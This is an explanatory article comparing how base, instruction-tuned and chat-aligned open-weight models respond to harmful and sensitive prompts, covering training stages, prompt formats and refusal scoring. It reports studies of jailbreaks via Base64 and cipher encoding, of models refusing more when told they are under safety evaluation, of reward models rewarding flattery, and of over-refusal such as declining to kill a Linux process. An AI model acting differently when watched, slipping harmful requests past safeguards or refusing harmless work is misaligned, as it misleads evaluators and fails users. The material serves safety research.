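# How base, instruction-tuned and chat-aligned versions of one open-weight model respond to harmful and sensitive prompts

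## What the base, instruction-tuned and chat-aligned versions are

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training covers all the training after that and turns the predictor into a model that answers people. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish versions from more than one point in this process, and these versions can respond very differently to a harmful or sensitive prompt.

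A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained on pairs of instructions and answers, which may or may not include refusals. A chat-aligned model has been trained to converse and, through examples or preferences, to decline harmful requests.

### Next-token prediction

Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*) as the one that comes next. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the average surprise at the token that really did come next:

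$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of $L$. The correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data and training can run over trillions of tokens. To generate text, the software picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it, and repeats until a special end token appears or the output reaches a length limit.

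A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because on the web one quiz question usually precedes another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this example and also prints real output from two models. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

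The difference also shows up when the user wants the model to continue a text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. Base models did so. Instruction-tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it, until the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue. So post-training changes the default behaviour, but the models can still continue a text when asked.

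Base models are less distinct from instruction-tuned ones than they used to be, though. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately mixing instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late phase of pretraining, on 100 billion tokens, to prepare the model for post-training. Milička and colleagues warn that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral saw text written by other language models. A modern base model may therefore sometimes answer a question quite competently, and that alone doesn't suggest that the file is mislabelled.

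### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with good responses and continues training with the same loss as before, except that normally only the response tokens count. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the response in the dataset, so the model learns to imitate those responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, while Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them synthetic. The model's behavior can change quickly. In an exercise from Lambert, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end where they should.

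Preference training teaches the model which of two passable responses is better, which demonstrations convey poorly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a separate reward model $r$ to their choices. The probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is modeled as $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the model as it was before this step.

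Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

Both methods reward the responses annotators prefer, so the annotators' guidelines matter a great deal. The model becomes more likely to refuse a request for a weapon if annotators mark a polite refusal as the better response, and less likely if they mark the helpful answer as better. The rejected responses also show the model what to avoid, which ordinary demonstrations cannot do. Verma (2026) notes a weakness in *What Broke & Why*: a learned reward model is itself a model, so flattery and padding can earn undeserved high scores.

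Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that judge with a program. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the program extracts the final number from its answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. It rewards any correct outcome, however the model reached it, and an arithmetic check doesn't measure harm. Extra training stages don't necessarily make a model safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tracked Olmo 3 across checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* and found no steady improvement in safety.

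Supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, and if every attempt scores zero there is nothing to strengthen. Verma had this problem with a search agent whose queries were all malformed. The reward stayed flat until a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples made some attempts succeed.

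Some developers depart from this sequence. The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, has an Instruct branch and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. A third branch, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, add a step in which the developer trains multiple specialist models and then distils them into one. The training between a base model and its chat-aligned version can therefore range from one modest run to dozens of large ones.

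### Following instructions and declining them

A model can be instruction-tuned without being safe, though people often treat the two terms as near synonyms. A training example that pairs a request for a tiramisu recipe with the recipe teaches the model to answer requests, but not which ones to refuse.

Some training datasets combine ordinary instructions with a separate set of refusals. *Think Before Refusal* describes a 2025 training set with 1,800 general instructions, such as a request about tiramisu, and 200 safety queries, such as a request for the steps to make a bomb. The two requests have the same grammatical form, but only the safety queries are paired with refusals. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) adds 100, 200 or 500 refusals to sets of 1,000 ordinary responses. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), models complied with fewer unsafe instructions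 as the number of safety examples rose, with no apparent loss of general ability, but too many examples made them overly cautious.

Released models show the same gap. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 follows instructions, but in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) it complied with about 70% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests. By the definitions above, it is instruction-tuned and only weakly chat-aligned, if at all.

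The names on download pages do not follow this distinction. Meta labelled its post-trained Llama 2 models "chat" and its post-trained Llama 3.1 models "Instruct", although it gave both generations safety training. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) uses "instruct" for any model that has had any post-training. A model labelled "Instruct" may therefore be either instruction-tuned or chat-aligned, and the only way to tell is to check the developer's documentation or test the model.

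### Open weights, chat templates and LoRA

Barolo sorts models by what their developers disclose. Companies keep the parameters of proprietary models private. Open-weight models have downloadable parameters, but usually come without the training data. A few fully open projects, such as Olmo, also release data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Open weights make it possible to compare versions of a model, but some developers publish only the finished one. Ettinger and colleagues point out, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

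The base and instruct versions of a model are two sets of weights for one architecture, so one set can be subtracted from the other. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build intermediate versions of 18 open-weight models, with weights $W_B + \lambda(W_I - W_B)$, where $W_B$ are the base weights, $W_I$ are the instruct weights and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. On 21 classic language tasks with worked examples in the prompt, the best score always came at some $\lambda$ below 1. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as an instruct model and 61.9 halfway between. Instruction-following was mostly best at or near $\lambda = 1$. Post-training evidently weakens some abilities while improving others, and differences between versions may have nothing to do with safety.

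A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that mark which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. It gives each message a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The formatted prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts tokens from there until it produces the marker that ends the turn. So a chat-aligned model is still continuing a document, but the document is now a transcript that is missing the assistant's reply. Templates differ between model families. A base model typically has no template and may treat the markers as unfamiliar text.

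LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it leaves $W$ fixed and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ (of size $d \times r$) and $A$ (of size $r \times k$), so that the layer uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, used LoRA to fine-tune six small models on a single modest GPU through Google Colab.

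The starting model is the checkpoint from which such a run begins. Many papers also call it the "base model", which can cause confusion. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, list Phi-3-mini among their "base models" but later explain that Microsoft has released only instruction-tuned Phi models.

### One question, three versions

Suppose someone types: "How do I open a lock without the key?" The responses below are invented illustrations of typical behaviour, not recorded output.

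Given a question about opening a lock, a base model might continue with similar questions, like the index of a household-tips site: "How do I open a lock without a locksmith? How do I open a lock that has rusted shut?" Or it might treat the question as the title of a forum post and write the post: "Lost the key to my shed padlock over the weekend, any ideas? Don't want to wreck the door." On another run, it might add a reply from a second user that answers the question well. None of these outputs is a refusal, and the last one helps only because forum threads often contain replies.

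An instruction-tuned model with no refusal training answers, "For a padlock, cut the shackle with bolt cutters. For a door, call a locksmith, who can open it and fit a new cylinder." It gives the same sort of reply no matter who owns the door.

When asked how to open a lock without a key, a chat-aligned model may attach conditions to its answer: "If the lock is yours, a locksmith is the safest option, and you may need to show proof of address. I can't help with getting into someone else's property." A more heavily restricted model may write, "I'm sorry, I can't help with bypassing locks." Most people who ask this question have lost a key, so the second reply is probably an over-refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless prompt, often because it resembles a harmful one.

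### Three kinds of test prompt

The lock question is only one sort of probe. Researchers use at least three, and they measure different things.

A direct harmful request is one that a chat-aligned model should decline, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb. Because these requests are written for an assistant, they are better suited to testing post-trained models than base models. A base model might respond with more questions about bombs, which would be neither a refusal nor help.

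Tests that give a model hateful text to continue suit base models much better, because base models are built to continue text. The best-known source of such prompts is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Hawkins and colleagues assembled 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from that collection, 1,000 chosen from it for their high severe-toxicity scores, and 400 from another benchmark about race, age, gender and religion. They let each model write up to 50 tokens and had a classifier score the result for hate speech. This hardly tests refusal, since a model can do well by continuing the sentence harmlessly.

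The lock question belongs to the category of sensitive but legitimate questions. XSTest, a widely used test set, includes harmless questions that share their wording with unsafe ones. Refusing these questions is an error, so a model that refuses everything would do very well on direct harmful requests and very badly here. Lambert recalls a well-known case from 2023, the period of Llama 2's chat models, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). The model declined, saying it would not help harm processes "or any other living being". He attributes such failures to the system prompts of the time as well as to training.

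## Choosing comparable versions and giving them the same prompt

The base and chat-aligned versions of a model have different weights, but researchers usually prompt them differently too, and either difference can change the answer. For example, when Llama 2 declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, its training and its system prompt may both have contributed. To attribute a result to post-training, researchers need versions that differ only in post-training and prompts that don't add another difference. They can find matched versions mostly by checking carefully, but a prompt that is fair to both versions is harder to find, and no option is entirely satisfactory.

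### What version labels leave out

The labels "instruct" and "chat" are poor guides to a model's safety training. *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and post-trained versions of Falcon, Mistral, MPT and Llama 2, using adversarial prompts that each included an example of bad behaviour and pressed the model to repeat it. The prompts covered eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and flattery, and the score was the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. On average, the instruct versions of Falcon and Mistral did worse than their base models, while MPT-chat and Llama-2-chat did better than theirs.

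Differences in training mostly explain the split. Mistral's first instruct model had no moderation mechanisms. MPT-chat's training data included a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Meta trained Llama-2-chat with repeated rounds of RLHF, partly to make it safer. Mo and colleagues' explanation for Falcon, the web text in its training, is weaker because the Falcon base model was also trained on web text. More generally, they seem right that a model tuned to follow instructions will follow malicious ones too, unless something in its training discourages it.

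These tests measured resistance to manipulation, so the results don't show how the eight models would have handled a plain harmful request. A base model may also do well on such a test because it doesn't understand what it is being asked to do. In every family that Mo and colleagues tested, the larger base models were manipulated more often than the smaller ones. The versions compared must therefore also be the same size, since comparing a 7-billion-parameter base model with a 70-billion-parameter chat model would mix the effects of size and tuning.

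The labels are no more reliable on plain requests. *Refuse without Refusal*, the source of the 70% figure for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, also includes three other released models of similar size. The table shows the share of prompts each model complied with. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, and the table uses only the harmless questions from XSTest.

| Model | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, harmless |
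|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 25% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3% | 4% | 76% |

All four names label the models as instruction-tuned ("it" is Google's abbreviation), yet compliance on AdvBench ranges from 3% to 69%. Someone who took Mistral as the typical instruct model would conclude that post-training barely teaches refusal, the opposite of what they would conclude from Gemma.

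The term "base" is just as misleading. Some papers use it for any starting model, as Hawkins and colleagues did, but *Refuse without Refusal* uses it in one place for the end product. The paper fine-tunes four true base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, but one appendix calls the fine-tuned models "base models". A reader who took that literally would think that Llama 3.1 8B complies with at most 3% of AdvBench prompts straight after pretraining, when those figures describe the model after safety training. Mo and colleagues list Vicuna among their base models, although it is a version of Llama fine-tuned on chatbot conversations.

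The term "aligned" can be equally loose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses it for any model with post-training beyond next-token prediction, whether or not that training had anything to do with harm. As with "Instruct", researchers have to check the developer's documentation or run a quick test to find out what kind of model it is.

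### Which developers publish the base model

Ideally, the base model in a comparison is the exact checkpoint from which post-training began. OLMo 3 meets this standard because its 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo-3-1025-7B, is the direct ancestor of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The Allen Institute has documented the training between them.

Shapira and colleagues assembled 120 other pairs from 23 families, including Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek, Falcon and SmolLM. Both models in each pair come from the same developer, and the researchers treat this as enough to isolate the effect of post-training. That is reasonable, but it assumes the developer released the checkpoint it actually built on, which outsiders can't easily verify when the training data and intermediate checkpoints are private.

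The availability of base models also varies within a family. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used base and instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 at three sizes, but Qwen 3 32B has no public base model. Maczan also used a Gemma 2 pair, and Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 27B. The Swiss Apertus project released both versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Plečko and colleagues had to leave Phi-4 out of their base-model comparison because Microsoft had withheld its base version, citing safety concerns. It therefore makes sense to check whether the exact model, rather than the family, has a base release.

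Recent instruct releases seem to include safety training more often than the 2023 ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a test of harmful requests translated into 60 languages. The smaller Apertus instruct model gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, the larger one 15.0%, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct 13.9% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 5.4%. Paraphrasing the requests changed these rates by at most about three percentage points.

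### Four ways to prompt a base model

The obvious way to prompt a post-trained model is with its chat template, but researchers have to choose a format for a base model. The main options are the post-trained version's template, a plain transcript, a set of worked examples and a sentence to complete. Each can cause or prevent refusals for reasons that have little to do with the model's weights.

**Using the chat template for both versions** gives them the same prompt, character for character. But a traditional base model hasn't learned the template's markers, including the one that ends a turn, so it may write the user's next message as well as the assistant's reply, and may continue until it reaches the length limit.

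Newer base models can follow chat templates reliably. The Qwen2 base models do, and Alibaba mixed instruction data into their pretraining. The same chat template can therefore make one family's base model look broken and another's look like a finished assistant. Some templates also contain a default description of a polite, helpful assistant, which acts as an instruction.

**A plain transcript** avoids the unfamiliar markers. The prompt labels the user's and assistant's words in ordinary text and ends just after the assistant's label. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a version for agent tasks that gives each speaker a plain heading. The software stops the base model when it starts writing a user or tool heading. Every base model gets the same set-up, with no worked examples and no adjustments for particular model families.

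A transcript that labels the replying speaker "Assistant" is probably the best default for direct requests, since interviews and chat logs have much the same form and a base model's training data will include many of them. But the label also suggests who is speaking, so the researcher is measuring how the base model predicts an assistant would reply, and small additions to the prompt can change that prediction completely. In the LessWrong discussion *base llms refuse too*, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare transcript and all of them when the prompt also included a sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant.

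**Worked examples** show the base model several questions with good answers before the real one. This makes the replies much more orderly and easier to score, but the model also learns the behaviour under test from them. *Refuse without Refusal* used a preamble about safe and honest answers followed by five examples, three of which refused a harmful request or explained why it was harmful. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B-v0.3 base model complied with none of the AdvBench prompts and 1% to 4% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts.

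The released instruct version of that model, without the examples, complied with 69% and 78%. It is far more likely that the base model was imitating the refusals in its prompt than that it had nearly perfect safeguards which Mistral's instruction tuning removed. The wording of the examples mattered too. The Llama 3.1 8B base model answered between 52% and 81% of the harmless XSTest questions, depending on whether the three safety examples contained a stock refusal, a reason or both. Leaving out the refusals wouldn't make the prompt neutral, either, because a list in which every question gets a direct answer encourages the model to answer the next one.

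The researchers left Qwen2.5-7B out of this experiment because it often ended its output immediately. If they had kept it and counted empty replies as refusals, it might have looked like the safest model.

**A sentence to complete** is the format closest to pretraining. For the lock question, it might be "The easiest way to open a lock without the key is". Completing it doesn't require a user or an assistant, so the base model's answer is less likely to be an imitation of a chatbot. But the wording leaves little room for a refusal, which would hardly be grammatical, and almost any natural ending will be an attempt at an answer. The post-trained version may also treat the fragment as a text to discuss, as Milička and colleagues found with their passages.

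Completion works better for questions with a short list of permitted answers. The researcher ends the prompt just before the answer, reads the probability of each permitted token and generates no text at all. If $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ and $D$ is the set of permitted answers, the model's score for $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{d \in D} p(d)}.$$

This test works on both versions, and there are no rambling replies to classify. However, the division can hide how little of the probability falls on either answer. Plečko and colleagues illustrate the method with a yes-or-no question about drug use at age 16, in which "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and "no" has 0.03. The formula gives "yes" a score of 25%, although 96% of the probability lies on tokens that are not answers.

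Shapira and colleagues guard against this by discarding any pair in which either model assigns, on average, less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers. When they removed the structured formatting from their prompts, the base models assigned so little probability to those answers that the results were unusable.

### Separating the weights from the format

Every format has drawbacks, so it is sensible to use more than one and see which differences persist. Maczan did this to study how models describe themselves, testing eight pairs of models under three conditions: the base model with plain text, the instruct model with plain text, and the instruct model with its chat template. The prompts included questions such as what it is like to be the model. An AI judge checked the responses for disclaimers ("I'm just an AI") and claims of experience ("I feel").

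With plain-text prompts, disclaimers appeared in 12% of the base models' replies and 36% of the instruct models' replies. Adding the template raised the instruct models' rate to 53%. The usual comparison, with each model in its own format, would show a gap of 41 points. The change in weights accounts for 24 of those points and the template for the other 17, so around two fifths of the apparent effect of post-training came from the format.

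Claims of experience rose from 5.5% in the base models to 15% in the instruct models with plain text, then fell to 1% with the template. The change of weights made such claims more common, and the template more than reversed the increase. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly suggest that post-training had suppressed these claims.

Maczan used only ten prompts of this kind, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The finding concerns how models describe themselves, and it isn't known whether refusals follow the same pattern. Maczan also didn't test the base model with the borrowed template, so the study can't show whether the template would have changed that model's answers too.

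Shapira and colleagues ran all four conditions on a very different task, predicting what people would choose in bargaining and other repeated games. With each model in its own format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, or 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with plain text for both and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template for both. They conclude that the base model's advantage comes from the weights. This is fair for the direction of the advantage, but its size also depended on format, since the ratio roughly halved when both models used the same one.

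The same four conditions suit a study of harmful prompts. Results in each model's own format are closest to what users will see, while results in a shared format are more informative about the training. Plain text is outside the conditions a chat-aligned model's developer trained it for, so its answers there shouldn't be taken as its normal behaviour.

The versions also need the same temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is), number of samples per prompt, length limit and rule for cutting off invented turns. A single sample at temperature zero is easy to reproduce, but it misses answers that the model gives only some of the time.

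### OLMo 3 under three framings

A single sentence of context can change the size of the gap between versions, even with matched checkpoints and identical prompts. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested the OLMo 3 7B base model and its Instruct version on 20 requests. Some were harmful, some were attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and others were ambiguous or harmless, such as a request for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*.

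Each of the 20 requests had two wordings and three framings. An introductory sentence described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. The researchers generated seven responses to each prompt, one at temperature zero and six with some randomness, for a total of 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 responses per checkpoint, or 280 per framing.

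A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, classified every response as a refusal, harmful compliance, a continuation of the prompt as if it were a template, or off-topic text. Its input included the request and the response but not the framing, so the word "evaluation" could not influence its classification.

The Instruct model refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation framing, 55.0% under the live framing and 47.5% under the neutral one. Burnat and Davidson give the gains over the base model as 33.6, 18.6 and 21.8 points, so the base model's refusal rates follow by subtraction:

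$$59.3 - 33.6 = 25.7, \qquad 55.0 - 18.6 = 36.4, \qquad 47.5 - 21.8 = 25.7.$$

| Framing | Refusal, base | Refusal, Instruct | Harmful compliance, base | Harmful compliance, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Live interaction | 36.4% | 55.0% | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 25.7% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

Post-training raised refusals and cut harmful compliance under all three framings. In the table, between 43% and 55% of the base model's responses were neither refusals nor harmful compliance, because the model had extended the prompt or gone off topic. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would have given the base model a harmful compliance rate about three times the one this judge found.

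The percentages cover all 20 requests, including the harmless ones, so they are not refusal rates for harmful prompts. Also, none of the four categories fits a good answer to a harmless question, which may be part of the reason the judge classed 35% to 45% of the Instruct model's responses as continuations of the prompt.

The two models' outputs also differed greatly in length, averaging 433 tokens per response for the base model and 31 for the Instruct model. A long, rambling response leaves more room for harmful content and for mistakes by the judge. About half of the Instruct model's responses to the more harmful requests were empty. Under the judge's instructions, an empty response counted as a refusal, so empty responses may account for much of the measured refusal. Burnat and Davidson don't state whether they applied the chat template, and they list its possible influence among the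 explanations they can't rule out.

The framing had opposite effects on the two models. The Instruct model refused most often under the evaluation framing, 11.8 points more than under the neutral one (p = 0.007), although its 4.3-point difference from the live framing could easily be chance. The base model refused most often under the live framing, by 10.7 points over each of the other two. Relative to the live framing, the evaluation framing lowered harmful compliance by 3.6 points in the Instruct model and raised it by 5.7 points in the base model, though the base model's result was just short of statistical significance. The measured effect of post-training on refusal therefore depended on the framing, at 33.6 points under the evaluation framing and 18.6 under the live one.

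Four other models in the study, Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all refused more under the live framing, as the OLMo base model did. These results don't support the interpretation that post-training teaches models to behave well when they are under test. Something in OLMo 3's own post-training may be responsible for its different result, but Burnat and Davidson did not examine its training data. Their evaluation sentence also contained the word "safety", which could have prompted caution by itself.

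The choice of judge matters at least as much. A second model, Llama Guard 3, labeled the same responses, and its agreement with the first judge was moderate for OLMo Instruct (Cohen's kappa of 0.42) but barely above chance for the OLMo base model (0.04). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected from chance.

Qwen judged whether a response helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard judged whether it contained unsafe material. For example, Qwen labeled a general explanation of lock-picking harmful, but Llama Guard labeled it safe. Llama Guard also labeled some refusals that named the dangerous subject as unsafe. It did the same for 45% of the empty responses, but the researchers overrode those labels.

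Under both judges, the Instruct model produced the fewest harmful responses in the evaluation framing. But with Llama Guard's labels, the difference in how the framing affected the base and Instruct models was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.159). The evidence is therefore stronger for the large drop in harmful compliance after post-training than for the reversal, which depends on one judge's labels.

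It also depends on very few prompts. Of the Instruct model's 48 harmful responses, 29 came from a single request, and sampling the same 20 requests more times would not fix that. Burnat and Davidson present the work as a pilot and plan a run with 480 requests. They estimate that it would take about 884 requests to detect a difference in refusals between the evaluation and live framings as small as the one they saw in OLMo Instruct, so even the planned run would be too small.

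## Scoring refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text

Researchers built most scoring methods for chat models, which usually either refuse a harmful request or answer it, so it is reasonable to count their non-refusals as compliance. A base model often does neither and may, for example, respond to a request for help with a burglary by writing an advert for door locks.

In *base llms refuse too*, Llama 1 7B often gave "incompetent refusals", answering that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". They expected this to miss some, and read completions by hand as a check.

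### Four outcomes instead of two

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, uses only two labels. A response counts as fulfilment if it gives substantial help with the request and as refusal otherwise, even if it is nonsense. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fulfilled 67% of the instructions in plain English and practically none in a Caesar cipher. The model couldn't read the cipher, but its failures to understand were scored as refusals, which made it look safe.

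Four classes avoid the problem:

- **Refusal:** the response declines the request, however bluntly or incompetently.
- **Harmful compliance:** the response gives real help with a harmful request, even if it opens with a warning or an apology.
- **Harmless or evasive answer:** the response is readable and on topic but gives no harmful help. It may offer safety advice or vague generalities.
- **Incoherent or off-topic text:** the response is empty, garbled or repetitive, or is about something else.

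*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) used a similar scheme, with one class for refusals and safe redirections and two for failed responses. Five small open-weight models each received 300 harmful requests, first in plain text and then in six altered forms. In plain text, 343 of the 1,500 responses were harmful. When the same requests were encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, 299 of those 343 responses became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. Mistral 7B answered a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A score that only separated refusal from compliance would have recorded most of these changes as improved safety.

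If $R$, $H$, $E$ and $I$ are the number of responses in the four classes, in the order above, and $N$ is their total, the main rates are

$$\text{refusal rate}=\frac{R}{N},\qquad \text{harmful compliance rate}=\frac{H}{N},\qquad \text{incoherence rate}=\frac{I}{N}.$$

Some researchers leave incoherent text out of the denominator. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, discard responses that fail an automatic check for repetition and echoes of the prompt, then compute the non-refusal rate on the rest. This matters little if a model is rarely incoherent. With a base model, it could remove a third of the data, and the removed responses probably wouldn't be a random sample, so it is better to report both $H/(N-I)$ and $H/N$.

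Harmful and harmless prompts need separate tables because refusing a harmless prompt is an over-refusal. For harmless prompts, the third class includes both good and evasive answers, so the judge should also record whether each answer was useful. Incoherent answers can also appear after narrow fine-tuning, so the fourth class isn't only for base models.

### Detecting refusals

The scoring method that takes the least compute is a script that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", usually at the start of the response, and labels everything else as compliance. When it finds a short refusal, it is usually right. Maddula used a rule of this kind to label 1,687 responses before sending the rest to a judge model. An audit included 37 of those labels, and a human annotator agreed with all of them.

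The problem is the responses that the script doesn't match. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate 1,361 responses to forbidden requests, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Phrase matching overestimated harm by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank more effective jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, below less effective ones (the correlation with the human ranking was −0.39).

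A list of refusal phrases can misclassify base-model text in both directions. A forum post that opens "I'm sorry if this has been asked before" would count as a refusal, while "Don't, you'll go to prison" would count as compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects rule-based scoring even for chat models because it handles soft refusals, partial help and warnings followed by help poorly.

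A trained classifier reads the whole response. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained one that gives separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. On a test of refusal detection it had an F1 score of 92.8, against 71.0 for a phrase list. (F1 combines the share of flagged refusals that are real with the share of real refusals that the classifier flags, and 100 is perfect.)

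The responses in WildGuard's training data came from post-trained models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, so its accuracy on a base model's rambling output is uncertain. Its refusal label is also binary, so a response that neither refuses nor complies, such as an advert for door locks, counts as "not a refusal". Treating every such response as compliance would overstate the danger.

The SORRY-Bench evaluator has the opposite bias. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,640 human labels, using their definition of fulfilment. Under that definition the advert counts as a refusal, so a base model that produces only adverts would look extremely cautious.

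### Detecting harm

Content classifiers such as Llama Guard label text as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Google's ShieldGemma gives the probability that a text violates each of four policies, including one on harassment. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and counts a response as unsafe when at least two of the three flag it.

Content classifiers don't measure refusal. Rao and colleagues point out that these classifiers can't distinguish a good answer to a harmless question from an over-refusal, because both are safe. When they treated every "safe" label from Llama Guard 2 as a refusal, its F1 score was 64.1, lower than the phrase list's. On base-model text, a content classifier may also flag a response that only repeats the harmful request, or a hateful rant that doesn't answer it.

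Rubric judges ask how useful the response would be to someone with bad intentions. In StrongREJECT, a language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A response that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores $(0.25+0.75)/2=0.5$. Incoherent text scores 0. Measured against the same human ratings that revealed the flaws in phrase matching, this judge had a mean absolute error of 0.08 and almost no overall bias.

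A rubric should also catch what *AnchorRep* (2026) calls "hollow compliance", a fluent answer with nothing usable in it. One such answer recommended a made-up device called the "Cerebro-Reader 3000".

StrongREJECT is therefore the best of these instruments for measuring danger in a base model, with two reservations. Refusals and gibberish both score 0, so a low average alone doesn't show whether the model is refusing or producing gibberish. And Souly and colleagues' human ratings covered only post-trained models.

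Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. This suits hateful text but is nearly useless for harmful instructions, because instructions for building a bomb can be worded politely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a model asked for political insults wrote a bland sentence about the economy. The SORRY-Bench evaluator labelled the response as fulfilment, but its toxicity score was only 0.04. Another response, which refused to insult foreign students and rebuked the user for being xenophobic, scored 0.55.

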